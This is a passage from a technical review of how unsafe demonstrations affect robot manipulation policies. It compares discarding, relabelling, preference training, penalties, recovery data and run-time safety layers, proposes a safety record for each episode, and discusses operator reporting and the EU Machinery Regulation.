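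### Five ways to choose the training data

The robot could easily cause damage in each of the five tasks. People steered it to shelve a cereal box among bottles and glasses, lift an egg, pour water near a laptop, add wood to a lit fire, and wipe a countertop, where pressing too hard damages the robot.

For half of the demonstrations, operators could see a health bar for each object, and damaged objects could also turn red. The bars showed damage outside the camera's view, such as when a bottle fell behind the furniture. For the other half, operators saw only the ordinary video. Balaji and colleagues trained a policy on each of five selections of the demonstrations.

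| Training set | Demonstrations used |
|---|---|
| All data | Everything, with or without live feedback |
| With live feedback | Only those recorded with health bars |
| Without live feedback | Only those recorded with ordinary video |
| Filtered episodes | Everything except episodes in which any object's health fell below 95 |
| Filtered moments | Everything except moments followed within eight steps by too much damage |

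Each policy had 30 rollouts on each task. A rollout counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task and every object's health stayed above 95. The policy trained on all the data finished the countertop task in every rollout, but safely in only 35% of them. The policy trained without live feedback shelved the cereal box safely in 13% of its rollouts.

On all five tasks, policies trained on all the data, or on the demonstrations without feedback, had high completion rates but much lower rates of safe completion. Policies trained on the three selections that used the damage score completed the tasks safely considerably more often, with little loss in overall completion.

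The comparison between the two feedback conditions is probably the most informative. Both conditions used the same tasks and the same number of demonstrations, but the operators had different information about the damage they were causing. The policies trained on their recordings also differed in safety. The comparison with all the data is harder to interpret because that set was twice as large as either half. The paper also gives conflicting totals for the demonstrations: 90 in one place, 450 in another, and a table whose entries add up to 360.

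On the cereal task, the policy trained without feedback repeatedly pushed toward the fragile objects. The policy trained on filtered episodes more often went to the other side of the shelf, where it had to push against a paper bag but was less likely to break anything. This resembles the invented case with the glass, in which the demonstrations contain two routes and the choice of episodes determines which one the policy takes more often.

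A further experiment suggests that policies can be less safe than their demonstrations. Balaji and colleagues trained a simpler policy to move a cup of water, using 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It completed the task in every rollout, but only 20% of the rollouts were safe. If it had copied the two kinds of demonstration in proportion, about half would have been safe. The policy described each action with a single bell curve, so it may have blended the safe and unsafe movements. Its only inputs were the positions and orientations of the gripper and the cup, so it couldn't respond to a spill.

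### A test on a real arm

Balaji and colleagues also transferred policies for the cereal and water tasks from simulation to a physical arm. They ran each policy ten times per task and judged safety by visible outcomes, such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop. The table combines the two tasks.

| Outcome in 20 trials | Trained without live feedback | Trained on filtered episodes |
|---|---|---|
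| Task completed | 14 | 15 |
| Task completed safely | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe behaviour, whether or not the task was completed | 15 | 3 |

With the first policy, 13 of the 14 successes were unsafe, compared with 2 of 15 with the second. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials.

According to Balaji and colleagues' project page, the safer policy kept farther from the laptop while pouring and made room for the cereal by pushing a box of crackers instead of glass bottles.

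However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing unsafe episodes. According to the paper, the comparison policy learned only from demonstrations recorded without feedback, while the filtered set drew on demonstrations recorded with and without it. The filtered set therefore probably contained many demonstrations by operators who could see the damage. But the project page says the comparison policy learned from all the data, which would better isolate the effect of filtering.

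The demonstrations were simulated, and the policies received the objects' positions directly instead of camera images. The results are good evidence that safer behaviour learned in simulation can carry over to a real arm, but they don't show whether people could filter real recordings accurately enough to get the same benefit.

### Selecting episodes by quality

Navasardyan and colleagues tested a broader kind of selection with the score they developed for RoboGrade. The score runs from 0 to 5 and combines safety with how smoothly the task went. A completed task starts with 5 points, while an incomplete one starts with 4 times the fraction of subtasks the robot completed. Problems then lower the score.

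| Problem | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Minor harm | 0.5 |
| Severe harm | 2 |
| One or two retries | 0.5 |
| Three or more retries | 1 |
| An incomplete task that the robot can no longer finish alone | 1 |

The penalty depends only on the worst harm in an episode, and any episode with some progress gets at least 1 point. If the robot shelves the cup but tips over a salt shaker without damaging it, it scores 4.5. If it shelves the cup but breaks the glass, it scores 3, the same as a harmless attempt that stopped three-quarters of the way through. The team chose these penalties by asking people to comment on candidate scores, and someone working with fragile or dangerous objects might reasonably choose larger penalties.

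The team generated the training data by running a policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in LIBERO-Object, where a simulated robot puts a named object in a basket. They disturbed the runs by opening the gripper early, pushing or shaking it, or shifting it sideways. This produced 1,926 rollouts, 79% of them successful. The simulator detected drops, collisions, and objects that the robot knocked over or moved, so the scores didn't depend on anyone noticing these events in a video.

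Navasardyan and colleagues built training sets from random episodes, successful episodes only, or the highest-scoring episodes. They matched the sets by number of frames because failed episodes last longer, and they gave each policy the same number of training updates. They tested every policy in 200 new scenes. The table shows how often the policies caused at least one harmful event, with the success rate in brackets.

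| Training frames | Random | Successes only | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 47.2% (83.2%) | 40.1% (91.4%) | 31.9% (95.9%) |
| 24,000 | 39.8% (91.4%) | 37.2% (95.4%) | 31.6% (97.4%) |
| 47,000 | 30.7% (99.0%) | 32.5% (98.2%) | 30.4% (99.2%) |

With 12,000 frames, or about ten minutes of movement, selecting only successful demonstrations reduced harm by 7 percentage points compared with random selection. Selecting by score reduced it by another 8 points, though part of that reduction may reflect fewer failures. If every failed rollout involved harm, harmful successes would make up 31.5% of rollouts with the success-only set and 27.8% with the highest-scoring set, a difference of 3.7 points.

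The training sets differed much more than this. Between 57% and 58% of the episodes in the success-only sets contained harm or a retry, compared with about 30% in the highest-scoring sets. But none of the selected successes scored below 3.5, so none involved severe harm, such as a broken glass. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of minor harm and repeated attempts.

At 47,000 frames the advantage had nearly vanished, even though the random set still included failures. Simple copying can't explain this, because a random set contains roughly the same share of harmful episodes at any size. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that variety matters more as the dataset grows.

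Another possible reason is that the team caused many of the errors artificially. A push or shake has little to do with what the cameras show, so a policy with enough examples may average it out. An operator's habit of brushing past the same glass would be consistent, so the policy would probably learn it. If so, the experiment may understate how much selection would help with a large set of human demonstrations.

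Contact with the table and other objects, measured as force multiplied by time, changed in the same way. With 12,000 frames, the policy trained on the highest-scoring data had 46% less contact than the one trained on successes. With 47,000 frames, the two were almost equal.

Even the best policy in the experiment succeeded 99.2% of the time but caused harm in 30.4% of rollouts. Some of that harm was probably trivial, because the count includes light bumps. But if better selection of training episodes can't reduce the rate below 30%, something other than harmful episodes must be contributing.

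### Errors that build up

A policy can cause harm that appears in none of its demonstrations. Suppose it moves the arm slightly too far to the left, toward a glass. The cameras now show a scene that the operators rarely encountered, which makes another error more likely. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* and *Physical AI* both describe this problem. Cleaner demonstrations wouldn't fix it, because if the operators never stray toward the glass, the dataset has no examples of moving away from it.

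In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that safe demonstrations aren't enough to make a policy safe. They generated 16,000 simulated demonstrations with an obstacle-aware motion planner, then trained three VLAs on them. In cluttered scenes, the policies still collided in 32% to 45% of rollouts, and 21% to 30% of their successes were unsafe. A collision meant moving a bystander object by more than 1 cm, turning it by about 6°, or pressing on furniture with a sustained force above 10 N. The planner may have made occasional contact too, but probably far less often.

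Collision rates also suggest that errors accumulate. π0.5 collided in 19% of rollouts when tasks used one skill and in 32% when they combined two to four. Rollouts that failed and had a collision rose from 10% to 23% of the total, while those that succeeded despite a collision stayed at 9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the robot drifted into unfamiliar situations, where it failed at the task and stopped avoiding obstacles. But this doesn't explain the collisions in successful rollouts.

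Demonstrations can also be safe without teaching the policy to avoid obstacles. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on equal numbers of demonstrations from different scenes and tested it among obstacles.

| Demonstrations | Completed in clutter | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Uncluttered scenes only | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Cluttered scenes only | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| Half of each | 50.2% | 36.0% |

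Demonstrations with obstacles more than doubled the rate of collision-free completion, mainly because the policies completed more tasks. The unsafe share of successes was about 34% with the first set, 31% with the second and 28% with the third. All of these demonstrations would get the same "no collision" label, although they teach different skills.

Peng and colleagues trained policies only on demonstrations that had passed their safety monitor. They found that adding more of these demonstrations didn't improve safe success on tasks that a policy hadn't mastered.

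### Tasks that force contact

Some tasks may be hard to complete without breaking a safety rule, whatever the demonstrations contain. This may be true of the kitchen task in which every success broke one of Fan and colleagues' rules.

A task can require contact without requiring excessive force. In the countertop task from Balaji and colleagues, the robot has to press on the surface to wipe it, but policies trained with the damage score still completed the task safely more often.

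If the human demonstrations for the simulated kitchens are free of unsafe behaviour, as *SafeCasa* assumes, then people can do the tasks safely and the policies didn't learn their violations from the demonstrations. But *SafeCasa* mainly covers drops and collisions, so a demonstration could count as safe there and still break Fan and colleagues' rules on force or tilt.

### Force that nobody can feel

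An operator who can't feel contact may press too hard without knowing it, and a policy trained on the demonstration may copy that force. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) found an example in simulation, where people packed a fragile light bulb and a heavy transformer block by squeezing a hand-held gripper. In one condition, the hand-held gripper locked when the simulated gripper touched the object, and the operator's further squeezing set the grip force. In the other, operators had no such feedback and judged the grip by eye.

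| Object and condition | Average force in demonstrations | Average force in rollouts | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb, with feedback | 5.66 N | 5.42 N | 94% |
| Bulb, without feedback | 18.46 N | Not reported | 0% |
| Block, with feedback | 22.82 N | 19.86 N | 97% |
| Block, without feedback | 15.83 N | 13.67 N | 99% |

A bulb rollout failed if the force exceeded 10 N, and every rollout by policies trained on demonstrations given without feedback exceeded that limit. In those demonstrations, the operators had squeezed the bulb harder than the block. A success label that recorded only whether the bulb reached the box couldn't have separated these demonstrations from the gentle ones. The two conditions also used different gripper controls, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference.

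*PACE* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison, in which the team changed only whether force feedback was on while people demonstrated plugging in a connector. With feedback, the demonstrations contained fewer extreme forces. In a single, simplified key-insertion task in *HapCompass* (2026), a policy trained on demonstrations with touch feedback succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 60% for a policy trained on demonstrations without it, and applied lower peak forces.

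The policy may lack force information too. If its cameras show the same image whether the gripper presses gently or hard, it can't use that image to correct the pressure. *FACTR* (2025) warns that even with a force sensor, a policy may rely on vision and ignore the force readings unless developers change how they train it. On real robots, Avdiu and colleagues found that using force data raised the number of successful gear insertions from 7 to 20 out of 20 attempts, but they didn't report whether it reduced harm.

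### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can act in the same rollout. For example, an operator might press too hard because feedback is missing, the policy might copy that pressure, and a small error might then send the arm into a glass. The table lists a suggested test for each cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying unsafe demonstrations | Train on equal amounts of data with and without unsafe successes | Less harm without them, even with large datasets |
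| Errors that build up | Measure how far the robot has strayed from the demonstrated paths when harm begins | Most harm begins far from those paths |
| Tasks that force contact | Ask careful operators to do the task under the same safety rules | They break the rules too |
| Missing force input | Train on the same demonstrations with and without force readings | Fewer excessive forces with the readings, but little change in visible accidents such as toppled objects |

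All four tests would need to apply the same safety rules to the demonstrations and the rollouts. Otherwise a policy could seem more dangerous than its operators only because its rollouts were judged more strictly.

The most useful missing experiment would probably be to search a dataset of real recordings, such as DROID, for unsafe successes, train one policy with them and one without, and count the harm each policy causes on a real arm. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Navasardyan and colleagues leave to future work whether scores from video can improve training on physical robots.

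## Should unsafe episodes be discarded, relabelled or learned from?

Unsafe episodes are usually worth keeping, though not as examples to copy. Discarding them is the simplest option, but it barely made the policy safer when Fan and colleagues compared several uses of the same rollouts. Training the policy to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones worked better. Other methods penalise unsafe actions or teach the policy to recover from them, but they need more detailed labels. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and much of it concerns episodes produced by policies rather than by people.

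### Discarding unsafe episodes

Discarding unsafe episodes makes most sense when they are common and plenty of safe ones remain. It also lets developers keep their usual training method. The best evidence for discarding is probably the test on a real robot arm by Balaji and colleagues, although filtering may not have been the only difference between the two policies.

Peng and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale by fine-tuning four VLAs on their 8,000 safe and successful demonstrations, 40 for each task. Fine-tuning raised the share of rollouts completed safely from almost zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. But when the robot touched an object relevant to the task, it still broke a rule 21% to 42% of the time.

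Fine-tuning also made the robots more active, which gave them more chances to cause harm. π0.5 touched a relevant object in 41% of its rollouts before fine-tuning and 84% after. Among rollouts with such contact, the share with a violation fell from 54% to 21%, but among all rollouts it fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. For SmolVLA, the share among all rollouts rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, because it had so often done nothing before fine-tuning.

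These results don't isolate the effect of discarding, because the baselines were policies with no training on these tasks rather than policies trained on unfiltered demonstrations. Much of the gain may come from learning the tasks at all.

Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 with 8, 20, 32 or 40 demonstrations per task. In the clutter tasks it never broke a rule, and extra demonstrations mainly helped it finish. In the cabinet tasks, safe completion stayed near zero and didn't rise steadily with more demonstrations. Peng and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need demonstrations of near-failures, recoveries and alternative safe approaches. A filter that keeps only clean runs would remove some of those demonstrations.

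### Several uses for the same rollouts

For a more direct comparison, Fan and colleagues used their 1,600 rollouts of π0.5, eight from each starting position, to train the policy further in several ways. They then tested each version on the same 200 episodes from new starting positions.

| Further training | Safe rollouts | Unsafe successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 14.5% | 99.5% |
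| Random successes, safe or not | 84.0% | 15.5% | 99.0% |
| Random safe successes | 86.0% | 14.0% | 99.0% |
| Safe successes with the widest margins | 86.5% | 13.5% | 98.5% |
| Safe successes, with those from the two least safe tasks repeated | 88.0% | 11.5% | 99.5% |
| All rollouts, tagged "good" or "bad" | 84.0% | 16.0% | 99.5% |
| Preference pairs, average of three training runs | 90.8% | 8.2% | 98.7% |

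Discarding unsafe successes gained 2 percentage points over random selection. That is four rollouts out of 200, so it could easily be chance. Choosing the episodes with the widest safety margins, which should also remove near-misses, did about as well.

One reason may be that only 13% of the successes were unsafe, so removing them changed the training set little. Discarding also removes the most data from the tasks where the policy performs worst. In the task where the bowl stands on a ramekin, only 61 of 160 rollouts were safe successes. Repeating the safe successes from this task and the cookie-box task in the training set reduced unsafe successes in the ramekin task from 15 to 8 of 20 test episodes, but in the cookie-box task they rose from 9 to 11.

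Relabelling keeps every rollout but marks which ones were good. Fan and colleagues gave each rollout a score of 1 if it succeeded safely and 0 otherwise, then subtracted the severity of its worst violation. They tagged a rollout "good" if it scored at least as well as the average of the eight rollouts from the same starting position, and "bad" otherwise. They added the tag to the written instruction during training, then always asked for "good" behaviour in the test.

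Suppose six of the eight rollouts succeed safely and two are unsafe successes with a severity of 0.4. The safe ones score 1, the unsafe ones score −0.4 and the average is 0.65, so the tags separate the two groups correctly. But if all eight are unsafe, the least severe still gets the tag "good". There were 1,408 "good" rollouts and 1,375 safe successes, so 33 rollouts that failed or broke a rule were wrongly tagged "good" for this purpose.

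The tag also had little effect on the trained policy. Asking for "bad" behaviour instead of "good" changed the rate of unsafe success by only two points.

Another form of relabelling is to write the safety rule into the instruction, which can help, but not reliably. Peng and colleagues tried this with three policies, using only safe demonstrations. Among rollouts in which the robot touched a relevant object, they measured the share that were safe. Adding the rule in plain English raised that share by 11 to 13 percentage points when the task was to close a jar before lifting it. In the stacking tasks, it lowered the share by 7 to 8 points for two policies and raised it slightly for the third.

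### Training a policy to prefer the safe success

Preference training compares two ways of doing the same task and adjusts the policy toward the better one. Fan and colleagues built 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting position. In a typical pair, the robot puts a bowl on a plate both times but pushes another object aside in the unsafe one.

During training, the policy tries to predict the actions in both rollouts. Let E be its average prediction error on a rollout, and E₀ the error of a frozen copy of the original policy. The loss for a pair is

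log(1 + exp(β[(E_safe − E₀_safe) − (E_unsafe − E₀_unsafe)])) + λE_safe

The first part falls as the policy gets better at predicting the safe rollout relative to the unsafe one. The parameter β, set to 200, controls how strongly this difference counts. The second part, with λ set to 20, keeps the policy close to the safe rollout.

If both errors start at 0.050, the bracket is zero and the first part is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then lowers the safe error to 0.048 and raises the unsafe error to 0.053, the bracket becomes −0.005 and the first part falls to about 0.31. The first part would also fall if both errors rose but the unsafe one rose more, which could leave a policy that does neither movement well. The second part discourages this. In early tests with β at 500 or 1,000, both errors rose, so the team chose a smaller value.

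Success labels can't be used to form these pairs because both rollouts have the same label. They could only be used to pair a success with one of the 23 failures, and the preferred success might itself be unsafe. Discarding the unsafe successes would also remove the comparison, leaving the policy without an example of what to avoid.

The benefit varied considerably across the three training runs, which reached 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% safe rollouts. The weakest run did barely better than repeating safe successes from the two difficult tasks, and each of the other methods was trained only once. Sampling also seems to matter. The three runs drew pairs equally from the nine tasks that had them, while a shorter run that drew pairs at random, so that one task supplied 37% of them, reached 87.5%.

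The experiment covers one policy on ten tabletop tasks, and nearly all the violations were displaced objects. It doesn't show whether preference training would reduce excessive force or spills.

Human demonstrations would be harder to pair, because operators rarely repeat a task from exactly the same position. If the safe demonstrations came from tidy tables and the unsafe ones from crowded tables, the policy might learn little about how to move on a crowded table. A team could reset the scene after an unsafe success and ask the operator to try again.

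### Penalising unsafe actions

Penalties can train a policy to avoid harm even in situations that no demonstration covers. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. Their simulated mobile robot received a reward for doing its task and a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The aim was to maximise the reward while keeping the average total penalty below a limit.

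Each step that broke a rule, such as by touching a lit stove, had a cost of 1. When a violation involved a sequence of steps, such as hitting an obstacle the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, the last step had the cost. Other rules covered getting stuck in corners, damaging fragile objects near the target and knocking down precariously placed objects.

Training balances the two aims by maximising

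reward − λ × cost

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 2, and a short route past a stove has a reward of 1 and a cost of 5, while a longer route has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 1. With λ at 0.01, the short route scores 0.95 and the longer one 0.89, so the policy takes the short route. Its cost is above the limit, so λ rises. At 0.05, the short route scores 0.75 and the longer one 0.85, so the longer route is better.

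Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning mainly to improve task success.

| Task | FLaRe: cost | SafeVLA: cost | FLaRe: success | SafeVLA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.36 | 1.85 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.08 | 0.37 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.36 | 8.08 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

Across the three tasks, total cost fell by about 84% and success rose slightly. This is a much larger safety gain than any in the previous table, but the tasks and measures differ. A cost of 8 could mean eight separate accidents or one collision that lasted eight steps.

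A limit on the average also permits rare disasters. If 99 episodes have a penalty of 0 and one has a penalty of 200, the average is 2, which satisfies the limit in the example. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticises SafeVLA's approach partly for this reason. Its method estimates the smallest safety margin the robot can expect from its current position. If the estimate is comfortably positive, training rewards only task progress. Otherwise, training ignores the task and pushes the policy toward safer actions.

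The method also needs little labelling, because a person or program only has to mark each training episode as safe or unsafe. A VLM then scores every frame on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. A simple statistical model uses the episode labels to convert these scores into margins. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, the policies had 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA on average, and their success rates were 13 points higher.

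The frame scores are only estimates, though. Every frame in an unsafe episode is labelled unsafe, including harmless ones from before the accident. VLMs also judge distance and contact poorly, and calibrating their scores can't recover an event they missed.

Labels on stored demonstrations aren't enough by themselves to penalise unsafe movements in reinforcement learning, because the policy also produces new movements, which need scores too. Reinforcement learning also lets the policy make mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not around people. *SafeDojo* (2026) reduces the need for real mistakes by using a video model to predict an action's consequences and their safety cost. Labelled accidents could help train or test such a model.

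### Keeping the recoveries

Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, collect examples of moving away from danger by deliberately steering the expert toward hazards while recording demonstrations. At each step, software adds a push to the expert's command:

applied action = expert's action + push toward danger

The software chooses the push that brings the robot closest to breaking a safety rule, and varies the push's maximum strength. The file stores the expert's action without the push. For example, if the software nudged an arm toward a glass and the operator steered it away, the policy would learn only the steering.

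Ciftci and colleagues tested this on a small flying robot that a person had steered around obstacles. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in 11 of 20 test flights, compared with none of 20 when the demonstrations included pushes toward danger. For a simulated wheeled robot, raising the maximum push from 20% to 60% of its steering range reduced collisions from 19% to 7%, but made the collision-free runs about 6% less efficient by the expert's measure. Random pushes didn't help, so the benefit came from steering toward danger.

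None of these tests involved manipulation. The method also needs a definition of danger and a model of how the robot moves. A push that is too strong may leave the expert unable to recover, so a team using a real arm would probably want to start with objects that don't break easily, such as plastic cups.

Ordinary accidents are different because the operator causes the error as well as correcting it. Suppose an operator drifts toward a glass and then moves away. Behaviour cloning on the whole episode teaches both movements. Training only on the recovery is better, but it requires labels for when the drift and the recovery began, which a single "unsafe" label for the episode doesn't provide.

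AGIBOT's recordings suit this kind of training because they include recoveries and mark error frames. In their survey, Ye and colleagues describe newer work that adds examples of failure and recovery to training data, and other work that finds useful segments in unsuccessful demonstrations. They recommend recording the situation before a failure, when the failure began, its cause, the recovery and the final outcome. Balaji and colleagues' experiment gives some support to labelling individual moments, since a policy performed more safely when they removed only the moments that led to damage.

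But an operator can recover the task without avoiding harm. They can pick up a dropped plastic cup and carry on, but they can't undo the damage if they break a glass. For safety, the most useful recoveries are near-misses, where the recovery happens before any harm occurs. Hardly any dataset labels them.

### Can a run-time safety layer replace the labels?

Another view is that developers can leave the demonstrations alone and stop unsafe actions as they happen. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety layer called AEGIS that works with existing VLAs without retraining. A VLM identifies the object most likely to get in the way, based on the instruction and the scene. Other software finds that object in the camera images and fits one ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it and another around the gripper.

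At every step, AEGIS chooses the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −10h

where h is the separation between the two ellipsoids. At 5 cm, the gap can shrink by at most 50 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero the gap can't shrink at all. If the policy's action already satisfies the rule, AEGIS leaves it unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested this with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes, with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. With the robot's full range of movement, the layer raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. Success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into its own path. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

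This is a strong case for using such a layer, particularly with a policy already trained on unlabelled data. But the layer also needs correct information about what is unsafe. If the VLM names the milk carton when the arm is about to hit a glass, AEGIS protects the wrong object. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the software has identified and enclosed the obstacle correctly, and it covers only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit something. A distance rule also doesn't prevent the robot from tilting a full cup or squeezing an egg. Developers would need other rules for those hazards, and labelled episodes to check whether the rules work.

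The layer can also create a need for more training data. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes moved the robot to positions rare in its training data, such as high above the table. The policy then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. They recommend training data that covers these positions.

In their own tests, Ciftci and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A safety filter with exact position data kept the aircraft on the runway, but the policy couldn't steer it back to the centre. When the filter estimated the position from camera images, it seldom stopped the aircraft from leaving the runway. SAFE-GIL training worked better with the exact-position filter than without it. A filter could also help with labelling, because each action it changes marks a possible near-miss.

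### The label each option needs

| Option | Minimum safety label | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Discard whole episodes | Safe or unsafe, once per episode | Enough safe episodes of every task |
| Discard only the unsafe moments | Start and end of the unsafe behaviour | Training that can skip part of an episode |
| Tag episodes as good or bad | Safe or unsafe, preferably with severity | A policy that responds to the tag |
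| Prefer safe successes | Safe or unsafe, plus the success label | Safe and unsafe attempts from matching starting positions |
| Penalise unsafe actions | A cost for each step, which a model may be able to estimate from episode labels | A simulator or another safe way to practise |
| Learn from recoveries | Start of the danger, start of the recovery and outcome | Demonstrations in which the expert recovers |
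| Add a run-time layer | None on the demonstrations | Live measurements and a definition of each hazard |

A dataset's publisher can't know which of these methods its users will choose, so the most flexible approach is to keep the unsafe episodes and label the type, start and end of each event, including any recovery. Users can still reduce those labels to a single safe-or-unsafe mark and discard the unsafe episodes, but they can't recover the timing from that mark alone or restore episodes the publisher has deleted.

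## What would recording these events require, and does any rule demand it?

A minimal safety record would need eight entries per episode, plus a note of who or what set each one. Software could fill in some entries from signals robots already store, but others need extra sensors or a person to watch the video. Neither EU law nor Shanghai's draft dataset standard requires such a record for training data. The EU's recording rules mostly cover robots already on the market or in use.

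### A minimal record

Existing schemes provide most of what is needed to record these events. RoboGrade labels harm separately from completion, AGIBOT marks where errors begin and end, and Fan and colleagues' margins measure how close a run came to a limit. The table is a proposal that combines these ideas, not an existing standard.

In this invented example, the robot puts the cup on the shelf but topples the salt shaker and passes close to the glass. The arm has a wrist force sensor and a depth camera but no touch sensors.

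| Field | Entry for the cup episode | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Success, cup on the shelf at the end | Operator |
| Harmful events | Salt shaker toppled, 6.2–6.9 s, minor (undamaged and within reach) | Reviewer |
| Smallest clearance | 4 mm from the glass at 8.1 s, give or take 10 mm | Software, from depth images |
| Peak force | 18 N at 6.2 s | Wrist sensor |
| Slip | Cannot tell | Software, because the gripper has no touch sensor |
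| Nearest person | Operator's hand, 1.4 m from the arm at 3.0 s | Tracked hand controller |
| Interventions | Not applicable, because a person steered throughout | Control log |
| Emergency stops | None | Control log |

The record stores clearance and force as numbers so that users can decide for themselves what counts as a near-miss. Because the clearance measurement could be off by up to 10 mm, the arm may have touched the glass, so a user who wants only contact-free episodes should probably leave this one out.

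A dataset has to record "cannot tell" separately from "none". Suppose reviewers find harm in 50 of 1,000 episodes, find none in 700 and can't tell in 250. The true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. If the dataset stored the 250 as "none", a user would calculate 5% and have no reason to doubt it.

The last column lets users discard labels from a source that proves unreliable. For example, if a model misses most severe harm, its "none" labels are much less reliable than a careful reviewer's. The last column should therefore include the model's name and version.

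### What software can fill in

A robot's control software can log when someone presses the emergency stop or takes over from a policy. Software can also find the peak force if a dataset stores wrist force, or estimate it less accurately from motor torque. In a simulator, software could fill in nearly the whole record.

Real robots usually need better sensors to record three entries: touch sensors in the fingers to detect slip, calibrated depth cameras to measure clearance, and cameras around the workspace or a tracking device to locate the nearest person.

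A person still has to watch the video to see what caused a jolt and whether anything broke. On most real robots, a person also has to judge whether the task succeeded.

The signals must also share a clock. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, calculate that when a person and a robot approach each other at a combined 2 m/s, a 100 ms timing error corresponds to 20 cm of distance. For an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, the same error corresponds to 5 cm, more than ten times the clearance in the example.

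Storage is hardly an obstacle. Liu and colleagues cite a teleoperation set-up that produces about 185 MB per second, or 3.7 GB for a 20-second episode, and the safety record would add only a few kilobytes to that.

### The cost of review

Published figures on cost and time mostly cover collecting and packaging data, not labelling harm. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate of about $180 for an hour of real-world driving data from several sensors, compared with $2.20 for simulated data, and caution that it isn't a universal estimate for humanoids. They also describe software that cut one stage of building a dataset from 926 seconds to 26, although the whole workflow became only six times faster. None of these figures measures how long a person needs to find and mark a collision.

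By a rough estimate, reviewing all 76,000 successful demonstrations in DROID for harm would add about 40% to the cost of collecting them. The demonstrations last about 350 hours and would have cost $63,000 to collect at $180 per hour. If marking harm takes three times as long as the footage, the review would take 1,050 hours and cost about $26,000 at an assumed $25 per hour.

Software could considerably reduce the time and cost of review. If it picked out a ten-second clip from every fifth episode, the clips would total 42 hours and cost about $3,200 to review, but this method would still miss most close passes.

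### Operators who mark their own episodes

The operator is the cheapest reviewer, having just watched the whole episode. But operators may have reasons not to report a bump. Their work can be very repetitive, and The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Viola Zhou's *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (2026) reports that the industry is mobilising large populations to collect robot data, so the work may soon employ many more people.

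There is little evidence on how employers pay and judge these workers. A Beijing city document, *List of Requirements for High-Quality Datasets*, gives one indication of what buyers want. Its entry on teleoperated humanoid data specifies consistent, fast movements and accurate grasps, but the entry's quality requirements don't mention collisions.

Operators who are judged by speed and consistency have little to gain from reporting that the arm brushed a glass, and even less if they must then record the episode again without extra pay. Nobody appears to have measured how often operators leave out such events.

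Employers could pay the same for an episode whether or not the operator reports a bump, and have someone else assign the harm label. American aviation has a precedent for protecting people who report. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots promptly report to NASA's confidential system, although the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Employers could also compare operators' reports with the force readings. If operators had reported only 10 of the 40 bumps that reviewers confirmed, self-reports would be a poor basis for a safety label. Where operators can delete a take, the project could at least count the deletions and record the reason for each.

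### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU. It takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

The regulation imposes two main recording duties. The first is to keep a log of "interventions" and new versions of safety software available for five years after each upload. "Interventions" probably doesn't refer to an operator taking over from a policy, since a nearby provision uses the word for people interfering with or changing the machine's software.

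The second duty applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. If such a system stopped an arm 5 cm from someone's hand, the record of that decision would in effect document a near-miss. But if the arm missed the hand by chance and the safety system didn't react, there might be no decision to record.

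It's less clear whether the second duty covers a policy that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. Both duties exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements. They don't require manufacturers to publish the records or use them to label training data.

Other provisions address dropped objects and emergency stops without requiring anyone to record them. Manufacturers must pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping whatever it holds, and most machines need an emergency stop.

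The regulation does mention near-misses, which it calls "close calls". When the European Commission decides which categories of machinery need stricter checks, it must consider known accidents and serious close calls. Member states supply this information every five years. The information could show that a type of robot is dangerous, but it wouldn't help anyone find a near-miss in a demonstration.

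Many demonstrations may come from robots the regulation doesn't cover. It excludes machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, as well as household appliances covered by certain other EU laws. A home robot might conceivably count as such an appliance.

### The EU AI Act

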